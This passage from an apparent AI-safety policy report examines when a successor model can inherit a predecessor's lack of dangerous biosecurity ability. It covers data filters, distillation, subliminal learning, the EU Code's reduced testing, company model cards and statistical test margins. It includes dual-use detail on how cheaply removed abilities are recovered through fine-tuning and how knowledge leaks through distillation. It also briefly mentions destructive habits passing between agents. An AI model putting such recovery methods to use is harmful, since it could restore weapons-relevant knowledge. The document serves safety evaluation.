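Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Matching its error in guessing amino acids took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. These are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. The compute for the largest model corresponds to 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or about $47 to $79.

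Much of this increase arises because a bigger model uses more computation per token, 4.1 times as much at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Dividing total computation by computation per token gives roughly 260 to 390 million tokens for the 150-million-parameter model, 920 million to 1.05 billion for the 650-million model, and 790 million to 1.31 billion for the 3-billion model. The data needed clearly rose from the smallest model to the middle one, but it may not have risen at all between the two largest.

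The results seem to conflict on how recovery changes with model size. In the protein experiments, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that the share fell. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. If a model ten times as large needs three times as many tokens to recover, its share triples when pretraining stays the same, but falls to three-tenths of the smaller model's share when pretraining also grows tenfold. The models and data also differed, which may have contributed.

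For inability credit, the absolute number of tokens matters more than the share, because the amount of data a customer or attacker has doesn't depend on how much the developer used for pretraining. Neither result justifies scaling up the reference version's recovery cost in proportion to the successor's size.

Roland and colleagues cannot settle the disagreement, because they gave every attacker the same half a million tokens. That equals about a fifth of the text on each removed subject in the smallest models' unfiltered training data, but only about 0.2% for the largest models. The larger models resisted better, but they also faced a proportionally weaker attack, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge.

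Measuring recovery against an unfiltered twin can also mislead. A larger filtered model has a wider gap to close before it matches its twin, but it starts from a higher score, and larger protein models gained more from the same number of fine-tuning steps. As models grow, reaching a fixed dangerous level could therefore take less effort even while matching the twin takes more. A developer should record the score after each stage of an attack to see how much effort it takes to reach *τ*.

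The headline costs also come from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, which matter little for safety. At 650 million parameters, performance on human pathogens from biosecurity control lists recovered after only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of compute, or about $4 to $6 at the same prices.

### The same filter on newer data

A filter's accuracy depends on the text it classifies. Rathi and Radford's token classifier scored 0.894 out of a possible 1 on educational web pages and 0.856 on a mixture of mostly academic papers. A developer who adds many academic papers to the training data may therefore get more errors from an unchanged classifier.

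Document length can also affect what the filter catches. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flags a document only if it contains at least two listed terms. If a new data supplier delivers papers cut into short passages, some passages will contain only one listed term and get through, even though the filter would have caught the whole paper.

Vocabulary also changes, and because the terms in that blocklist come from a fixed set of papers, it cannot include names coined later. A list drawn up in 2019 would not have contained "SARS-CoV-2". It might still have caught many papers on that virus through older words such as "coronavirus", but the developer would have to check. Even a filter based on official classifications needs upkeep. When Maiwald and colleagues compiled their list of dangerous pathogens in 2026, they had to add nine groups by hand because software could not match their names.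 They also added three hantaviruses that cause human disease but had no recorded human host in the database they used.

An English blocklist can miss nearly all text in other languages. Text written by other models is harder to judge, because a model can explain a laboratory method in everyday words that aren't on a list of technical terms.

More documents on the removed subject get through the filter as the corpus grows, even if the filter stays just as accurate. Suppose 1% of documents are on that subject and the filter misses 2% of those. The last column shows what happens if new vocabulary also raises the miss rate to 5%.

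| | Original corpus | Four times larger | Four times larger, 5% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 100 million | 400 million | 400 million |
| On the removed subject | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Missed by the filter | 20,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |

In the middle column, the missed documents are still 0.02% of the corpus, so a developer who looks only at percentages will see no change. To keep the number of missed documents at 20,000, the developer would have to cut the filter's miss rate to 0.5%. The extra documents matter more if they contain new information than if they mostly repeat the old ones. Developers also usually train larger models on larger corpora, and a larger model may learn more from each document.

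Rathi and Radford's scaling experiments give some reassurance. Their training text grew about thirtyfold from the smallest model to the largest, and their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, so the amount of missed text must have grown too. Even so, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. But when they deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase from a low error rate made filtering much less effective. A successor's filter can therefore be nearly as accurate as the old one and still remove noticeably less of the ability.

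One remedy is to lower the threshold so that the filter removes more doubtful text. This reduces general ability somewhat, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models could learn most of what they needed from the remaining text. The developer also has to filter from the start of training. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective, so a successor trained with the same filter only in the later stages should not receive the same credit.

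### A different architecture

Nobody seems to have trained different model architectures on the same data with the same filter. The trend with size appears both in the protein models, which use the text on either side of a gap, and in language models, which use only the preceding text. This suggests that the trend does not depend on one particular design, but each team varied size within a single family of models.

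Some architectures would put a successor outside the original claim. Some protein models retrieve related sequences while running, and Maiwald and colleagues expect that filtering may be less effective for them because the model can learn from viral proteins it retrieves. A language model with built-in retrieval has the same problem as one with a search tool. A successor also trained on images needs an image filter, because a text filter cannot catch a photographed page or a diagram.

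Methods that confine knowledge to removable modules have more settings to get right. At 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues changed how their training procedure combined updates from different subjects. In a check at 200 million parameters, the same change greatly improved performance on the subjects the model was supposed to keep and left performance on the removed ones almost unchanged. This result is encouraging but comes from a single run, and a developer who makes such a change in a much larger model has altered the old recipe.

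### OpenAI's reuse of the GPT-4o filters

OpenAI did something similar with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. It filtered their pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o's pretraining data ran to October 2023, and OpenAI filtered it with its Moderation API and safety classifiers. The gpt-oss data ran to June 2024, so OpenAI was applying the old filters to up to eight months of newer text. Its account of pretraining mentions the reuse in one sentence and gives no miss rate for the new data.

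To show that gpt-oss was safe to release, OpenAI relied on the deliberately dangerous version that Wallace and colleagues trained, rather than on the filters. This test works whether or not the filters were up to date. But the result does not show how much the filters contributed, so it provides little evidence that can carry over to the next model that uses them.

OpenAI would have needed to train a second model the same way, but without the filter, to find that out. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth as many hours, so an unfiltered version of it might have cost around $0.9 million.

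### Checking the filter before testing the successor

A developer can check the filter on new data before the main training run by having specialists read a sample of the documents that the filter kept. The sample can draw heavily from places where misses are likely, such as new sources, recent papers and other languages, and the developer can then estimate a miss rate for each. This is more efficient than sampling at random. In the example above, only one document in 5,000 is a miss, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two misses, too few to tell a 2% miss rate from a 4% one.

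The developer can then train two small models on the new data, one with the filter and one without, and compare the gap between them with the gap between a similar pair trained on the reference version's data. If the gap has shrunk, the filter has probably stopped catching some of what it should, and the developer can repair it cheaply. If the gap has not shrunk, the developer can credit the successor with a working filter. The developer still has to measure the finished successor's score and recovery cost, because small models cannot show how much a large one will learn from the text that remains.

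## Successors distilled from another model

A developer who trains a model from scratch can screen every document in its training data. In distillation, the student model also learns from a teacher model, and some of what it receives is not text that a filter can read. How much credit carries over depends on the teacher's knowledge, which of the teacher's outputs the student is trained on, and what the student's initial weights contained.

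### What a teacher can pass on

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, the developer trains the student to reproduce all the teacher's probabilities, which show how the teacher ranks the alternatives as well as which token it favours. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used this method to teach a student to recognise handwritten digits without showing it a single 3. After they adjusted its general tendency to answer "3", it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test.

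A student model can learn even facts that follow no pattern from a teacher's probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers to memorise random labels, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for some of the examples. The students beat chance on the examples they had not seen, and in some settings got all of them right. In a small case with three labels, they scored about 50%, compared with about 30% for students trained on the labels alone. More information leaked when the researchers smoothed the probabilities, a standard step that raises the probabilities of less likely answers.

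A developer can instead train the student on the teacher's written answers. Text carries less information per token than the full list of probabilities, but it can explicitly include anything the teacher has learned. The developer can inspect and filter the text, but checking its topic may not be enough. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that had learned the content of benchmark tests and were then used to train students on unrelated material. The students' benchmark performance improved under all four forms of distillation tried. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the style of the questions.

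A teacher can also write the student's training material or grade its work. A pass-or-fail grade is a poor way to teach facts because it carries at most one bit of information and can only reward an answer the student produced. On-policy distillation gives the student far more to learn from, because the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token of the answer the student writes.

### The argument from the absence of a source

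Suppose the teacher is a filtered reference version that never learned the removed subject, and the student starts from random weights. If the developer adds no other data on that subject, the student has no source for the removed facts, so it should lack them too.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested almost exactly this case. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same size on the English alone. The English-only model was the teacher for two students, one starting from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly, so all three models seemed equally unable to use Korean, judging by their outputs.

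The team then fine-tuned all three on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each point. The student with random starting weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the teacher, while the student that had started as the bilingual model relearned it much faster. The pattern was the same for a 300-million-parameter model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

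Even if the teacher truly lacks the knowledge, a student that starts as an ordinary pretrained model gets no credit for that, because its own weights may still hold the knowledge. Training on text with no useful content might even help bring it out. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models could improve by training on plain text they had generated themselves, and concluded that this training amplified knowledge the models already had.

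Extra data can break the argument in a way that is easy to miss. Both students in the Korean experiment processed Korean text during distillation, but they learned to copy the teacher's poor predictions of it and not the words that actually came next. Many developers combine the two targets. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write the combined training loss as

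(1 − *a*) × (error on the actual next token) + *a* × (distance from the teacher's probabilities).

If *a* is less than 1, the student also learns directly from the text. The developer then has to filter that text to the standard recorded for the reference version, no matter how ignorant the teacher is.

The argument is also weaker for skills than for facts. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with additional reinforcement learning improved its students even on training problems the teacher had failed to solve. A teacher made by the same recipe as the student did not help, even on problems it had solved. A teacher can evidently pass on useful habits of reasoning without knowing the answers. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) also cites Microsoft's Phi-4 as evidence that students can surpass their teachers. A developer can therefore argue that a student lacks the removed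 facts because its teacher did, but not that the student will be no better than its teacher at planning a project or solving laboratory problems.

### When the teacher only hides what it knows

An unlearned teacher fails the tests but may still have the knowledge in its weights. The argument can still hold, because distillation copies the teacher's behavior rather than its weights. If the hidden knowledge has no effect on the teacher's outputs, nothing in the student's training can reproduce it. Someone might then be able to recover the knowledge from the teacher, but not from the student.

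Lee and colleagues tested this by applying three unlearning methods to the bilingual and arithmetic models, then distilling the unlearned models into newly initialized students. The students relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data for unlearning, but all of it for filtering.

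The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic test, the best teacher still answered 80% of additions and subtractions correctly but only 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. Another teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well. Some of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove may have passed to that student. The leaks that Behrens and Zdeborová found came from teachers that made no attempt to hide what they had memorised, so they don't show how much an unlearned teacher's probabilities reveal. They do show that a teacher's failure to answer questions is not enough, because the knowledge must also leave no trace in the probabilities that the student copies.

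Distilling into random weights takes about as much computation as pretraining again. To reduce this, the team developed UNDO, which shrinks the unlearned model's weights, mixes in random noise and then repairs the damaged model by distillation. More noise gives more resistance to relearning but makes the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. That figure is based on training steps, and running a teacher of the same size adds roughly a third to the computation in each step, so the saving may be small.

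The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge. The team applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They had the resources to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data, so they used little noise. The model became more resistant to relearning but lost about five percentage points on a test of general knowledge. This trade-off was similar to that of other methods. When the team used the noise level that had worked for Korean, the model's general knowledge score fell to chance and did not recover. Nobody has yet shown that a full copy into fresh weights removes hazardous biology from a commercially useful model.

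### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example from their experiment in which a teacher was prompted to be obsessed with cats and then continued sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

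Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theory behind that condition, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose both models start from the same weights and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction *Jᵀ*(*Jd*). The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

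*d* · *Jᵀ*(*Jd*) = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about. This guarantee is lost if the models start from different weights, because their *J* matrices then differ. "Random weights" in the argument from the absence of a source should therefore mean newly drawn ones. A student that starts from its teacher's random weights still shares a starting point with it, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest in that setting.

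A liking for cats is a disposition, whereas inability credit concerns knowledge and abilities. An early experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues suggests that abilities can pass in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes how a small teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits. The student learned only from three extra outputs that played no part in the classification, yet it identified more than half the digits, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

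In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in language models. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. This strengthened an ability the student already had, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

Another experiment tested an ability the student could not already have had, predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated network. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. After training on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's written words explained none of it. The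 task is artificial, but developers can no longer assume that only preferences pass from teacher to student this way.

It is less clear how much protection separate starting points give. Dubiński and colleagues found none of the letter-counting ability in a student from a different model family, although that student could learn to count letters when trained directly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary for transfer. But Tang and colleagues transferred preferences between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

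In these experiments, transfer through number sequences was usually much weaker when the teacher and student didn't share a starting point. When both came from the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Distillation on probabilities depended less on a shared starting point and passed on a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

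There seems to be no published case of factual knowledge about a dangerous subject passing between separately initialised models through unrelated text. Starting the successor from newly drawn weights is therefore a sensible precaution, as is training it on the teacher's text instead of its output probabilities when the teacher has knowledge the successor should not acquire. The record should also name the teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that destructive habits survived filtering of the training data, and it likewise argues that a model's teacher belongs in its safety case.

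### A filtered student with a teacher that knows more

Developers have a strong commercial reason to teach a small filtered model with the strongest model available, because the small model then improves quickly. The argument requires a teacher with the same filter, which the strongest model is unlikely to have had. There seems to be no published experiment measuring how much of the removed subject a model with filtered pretraining data learns from an unfiltered teacher.

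Tang and Yang (2026) made the closest measurement in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They invented 25 "facts", each a table of random digits that a model could only memorise. The student learned 20 of them, and one teacher learned all 25. Another teacher knew the same 20 as the student but could combine them in more complicated calculations. After the usual form of on-policy distillation, students answered 79% of the new kinds of calculation correctly, compared with under 1% in the control group. On the five missing facts, they averaged 13%, though one model reached 33%.

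The reason lies in how the method measures the distance between the two models. Let *p* be the teacher's probability for a token and *q* the student's. The two common measures, summed over all tokens, are

forward: Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)  reverse: Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*).

The reverse measure weights each token by the student's probability, so it does little to correct the student about an answer it would hardly ever give. If there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 90% while the student gives it 0.1%, the forward measure pushes the student towards that answer about a hundred times as hard as the reverse measure does. When Tang and Yang switched from the reverse measure to the forward one, recall of the missing facts rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

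They found a similar split with real questions. A teacher answered 85% of questions about events in 2026, but its student scored only 10% after training on those same questions, slightly worse than before. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score on competition problems from 17% to 24%. A filtered student might therefore stay ignorant of isolated facts, even if its teacher knows them, when the developer uses the reverse measure. That is a fragile basis for credit, because a routine change to the training code would remove it and the student gains reasoning skill either way.

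The stage of training also matters. He and colleagues found that moderate distillation with the forward measure improved both reasoning and factual recall in students that began from random weights. In students already extensively pretrained, it improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts compared with ordinary training. The training text contained the facts in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher can supply them alone. Still, a developer has more reason to worry about a teacher that has the knowledge in question if it is used from the start of pretraining than if it is introduced later.

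Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, teach the student more than the answers alone do. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a student trained on a teacher's actions and reasoning completed 41.5% of a set of web tasks, compared with 33.6% when trained without the reasoning. In a dangerous subject, traces could contain the intermediate steps and corrected mistakes that published papers leave out, and a developer who screens only the final answers would miss them.

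Synthetic textbooks are the most direct way for an ability to return, because a teacher model that has the removed knowledge can restate it in new words. They can also amplify a filter's mistakes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how GPT-4 expanded a small collection of documents into a large and varied one, and a student trained on the result acquired the knowledge in the originals. If a filter misses ten papers of 6,000 tokens each and a teacher rewrites each in a hundred ways, the student trains on 6 million tokens about them instead of 60,000. The student still sees only the content of ten papers, but is much more likely to remember it.

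Some methods train a student model on its weak subjects, which can include those its developer deliberately filtered out. *QVAC Genesis III* collects questions that a student gets wrong and has a teacher write explanations that correct the errors. If the developer had removed virology, the student would do badly on virology questions, and the teacher would write explanations of virology unless someone excluded the subject. The developer should therefore filter the prompts and everything the teacher writes, including its reasoning. It would be safer to have a model trained on filtered data write the material.

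### How much credit each combination supports

The table assumes that the developer also tests the finished student, because even the best combination explains only why it should lack certain facts.

| Teacher | Student's starting weights | Training data | Credit for the missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered reference version | Newly drawn random weights | Text that passed the recorded filter | Most of the credit; the developer measures the student's own score and recovery cost |
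| Unlearned model | Newly drawn random weights | Filtered text with the teacher's probabilities or answers | Some, if the student relearns about as slowly as a filtered model |
| Filtered or unlearned model | A model that once had the knowledge | Any | None from the distillation |
| Unfiltered model | Random weights or a filtered model | Written answers and reasoning that passed the filter | Little; the student needs a full retest |
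| Unfiltered model | Any | The teacher's probabilities, or unscreened synthetic text | None before a full retest |

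## Reduced testing in place of a full retest

The developer has to test the successor even when the kind of change suggests that an ability has not returned. A reduced test is a smaller set of tests meant to confirm that the successor is no more capable in the dangerous area than the reference version. Appendix 2 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest existing rule on when such a comparison is enough.

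### The EU's rule for similar models

Independent experts wrote the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, such as help with chemical and biological weapons.

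Appendix 2 lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer compares single versions, one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The earlier model must first count as a "safe reference model", which requires that:

1. the developer has put it through the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office, or the model was on the market before the chapter came out;
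2. the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for a company's own models;
3. nobody has other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

The exception for older models is a weakness for inability credit, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody ever showed that it lacked the dangerous ability.

The newer model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

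1. the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
2. it scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability, although the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
3. the developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

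It is sensible to test general ability too, because a model that reasons better may need less of the missing knowledge. The developer must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", for which the Code gives no figure.

The exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny. The developer need not have independent evaluators test the model before release, give outside researchers free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip some periodic updates. The developer must still justify the model's status to the AI Office, but the exemption removes the outsiders most likely to notice an error in the comparison.

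A reference model can lose its status, for example because someone finds a way to bring out an ability that the original testers missed. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or do all the testing it had skipped. That delay may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, but if the weights are published, people can keep copying them throughout.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together and demonstrates the safety of the largest. The rule fits that case well because the smaller models should be weaker, but a successor is usually meant to be better than its predecessor.

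### Relying on another model's results

Google DeepMind has used one model's test results for another throughout its Gemini 3 series. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is the less capable of the two, but later cases are harder to defend.

Google DeepMind fully evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes a "safety buffer" that lets the company rely on such an evaluation for later models. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level of dangerous ability. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed under the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for cybersecurity.

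Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describe two later releases that used those results. The company ran additional cybersecurity tests on both. For the other risks, it reported that its assessments had found no material increase over 3.1 Pro, but gave no scores. It had chosen 3.1 Pro as its most generally capable model, yet 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in the 3.6 Flash card's table, including a test of machine learning engineering, on which it scored 63.9% against 42.6%. Google's framework covers the risk of automated machine learning research, although the company had used a different test for that risk on 3.1 Pro.

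Scores like these would fail the EU's second condition unless Google could show that the increases did not matter for the risk in question. In the card, Google argues under its own framework and does not mention the Code.

The company ran another full evaluation in August, on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did cross the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), some of the experts who tested the model got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. The company still placed it below the critical level because average results were modest and experts had to steer it to some of the details.

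The buffer worked in one sense, since the full evaluation came before any tested model reached the critical level. But nobody outside Google can tell whether 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash had already crossed the alert threshold. The standard may also have changed. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked" levels in an April 2026 addition to its framework announcement, so the company assessed 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash under different versions of the framework.

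A month later, the company applied 3.7 Flash's results to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The reasoning behind the buffer no longer held for weapons, because 3.7 Flash had crossed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) instead bases its conclusion on a finding of no material increase over 3.7 Flash. It gives no scores to support that finding and mentions no extra tests like those 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash had in cybersecurity.

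Anthropic has tended to compare a new model with a stronger one while also running its own tests. In May 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model, and in July that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought it reasonable to treat Opus 5 as below the thresholds that Mythos had not reached, provided that its lower price and higher speed made no difference. Price and speed could matter for a task that needs thousands of attempts.

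These companies base inability credit on test results. Their cards don't describe what training left out, so the argument depends entirely on the comparison between versions. Fortune quoted a governance expert who criticised Google's plan to publish its fuller safety report only "once per model family", because fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they came from.

### How many questions it takes to show no increase

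A small test will often miss a real difference between two versions, so a developer who finds no statistically significant difference cannot conclude from that alone that they are equally incapable. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. The same statistics apply to claims that a successor is no better than its reference version.

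Suppose the developer draws 400 questions for each version from a large pool, and both versions answer 22% correctly. With the usual 95% confidence, the largest true increase that the results leave possible is

(successor's score − reference's score) + 1.645 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions for each version. The first term is zero here and the second is 4.8 percentage points. If the successor had scored 26%, the difference would still have been within the margin of error, and the true increase could have been nine points. On a test of only 100 questions, the margin would be twice as wide. A rule that accepts any result "within the margin of error" therefore makes it easier to pass by testing less.

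A test that cannot rule out a five-point increase could miss the loss of roughly half the effect of the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model in that paper scored 7.6 points higher than the strong-filter model on multiple choice and 11.9 points higher in the second format.

The developer should instead choose a margin *m* in advance and require evidence that any increase is smaller than *m*. The number of questions needed is

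*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a successor that has really gained *m*. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing a successor that has not changed. For a two-point margin and scores near 22%, each version has to answer about 5,300 questions, but the full WMDP-Bio test has fewer than 1,300.

Giving both versions the same questions helps because neither can score better by drawing an easier set. The share of questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right, *d*, then replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in both formulas. Singh found a median *d* of 12% across 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals, which reduces the requirement for a two-point margin to 1,855 questions. Singh applies this formula to a two-sided test, for which it gives a success rate nearer 60% than 80%, but the formula is right for a developer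 who only needs to exclude an increase.

The table shows the largest increase that remains possible when both versions get exactly the same score.

| Questions per version | Separate questions, both scoring 22% | Same questions, *d* = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 868 | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,855 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5,305 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

If a model and its successor score the same on 868 shared questions, that is barely enough to rule out a two-point increase. But a successor with unchanged ability would pass this test only about half the time, because chance alone will often put its score slightly ahead.

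Sharing questions may save less for inability than for compression. If two versions guess independently and each gets 22% right, they will disagree on 34% of the questions, and sharing them saves nothing. Compressed copies keep nearly everything about the original, including how it guesses. A lightly fine-tuned successor probably does too, but a model retrained from scratch may not, so the developer has to measure *d* for the pair in question.

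Developers can also undermine the test by choosing the margin after they see the data. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports comparisons on 542 programming tasks with a three-point margin, and acknowledges that the team chose the margin this way. After correction for multiple comparisons, two of the results narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited had a margin declared in advance.

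The score difference between the reference version and its unfiltered twin is a good starting point for setting the margin. In the second format of *Deep Ignorance*, a two-point margin is about a sixth of that difference. A margin of one tenth of the difference would need more than 5,000 shared questions, even at a *d* of 12%. For most dangerous subjects nobody has that many good questions, so a developer relying on scores alone will have to accept a fairly loose margin and state how loose it is.

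The developer also has to score both versions the same way. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, the model's score on a mathematics test went from 23.2% to 56.6%. An old score for the reference version is therefore a poor substitute for running that version again alongside the successor.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a developer allows each version to score up to two percentage points more than the one before. Over six versions, the score could rise twelve points, from the strong-filter model's 24.4% in the second format of *Deep Ignorance* to 36.4%. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, so six acceptable changes could undo the filter's entire effect on this score.

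Nuclear operators face the same problem with radiation doses, but the increase they are allowed shrinks as they get closer to the limit. If ten changes in a row each use a tenth of the remaining margin, about 35% of the original margin (0.9¹⁰) is left. The dose never reaches the limit, however many such changes follow.

That solution works for operators because they calculate doses, but a developer has to estimate a score from a sample of questions. A smaller allowance needs a larger sample. If the reference version is ten points below the danger level *τ*, the first allowance is one point and requires about 7,400 shared questions at a *d* of 12%. The tenth is about 0.4 points and requires about 49,000.

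A simpler remedy is to compare every successor with the original reference version. The total permitted increase is then two points, however many versions there are. Anthropic's policy once had a rule of this kind. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the policy required comprehensive evaluations when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had them. Small increases across several releases could therefore add up and trigger new evaluations, although "notably" left plenty of room for judgement.

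Even with a fixed reference, mistakes accumulate. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a successor that is too capable, the chance that at least one of six such successors passes is 26%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, study this problem in AI agents that analyse drug studies and product experiments. They worry that repeated updates will make an agent report false positives too often.

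They test each update on newly simulated data alongside a fixed reference analysis, and tighten the standard every time. The permitted chance of error for update number *r* is proportional to 1/*r*², so the sum stays within a fixed limit however many updates follow. If the limit is 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the sixth less than 0.1%. In their two examples, the target false positive rate was 5%. The actual rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without this validation and stayed below 5% with it.

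The new data matter as much as the stricter standard. Sun and colleagues point out that an update could copy the correct decision for every stored test case and get everything else wrong. A developer who adjusts an unlearning procedure until the score on one benchmark falls may do something similar. But specialists have to write new virology questions, while Sun and colleagues can simulate as much data as they like. With a two-point margin and a *d* of 12%, their schedule would need about 2,200 new questions for the first successor and 4,800 for the sixth.

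A cumulative budget is another possible remedy. For test scores, it adds nothing to comparison with the original, because when all versions answer the same questions, the increases from each version to the next add up to the difference between the first and the last. A budget is more useful for quantities the developer can count, such as tokens of training text on the removed subject, because a test may not detect a small amount of new knowledge until later training adds to it.

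Developers can also require a full retest after a set number of changes or a set period. This is the only remedy that detects what the reduced test cannot measure, as when Google's August evaluation found that a Gemini model had crossed the alert threshold for weapons. Nobody has a good basis for choosing the interval, but three successors or six months would be a cautious start for models that change quickly.

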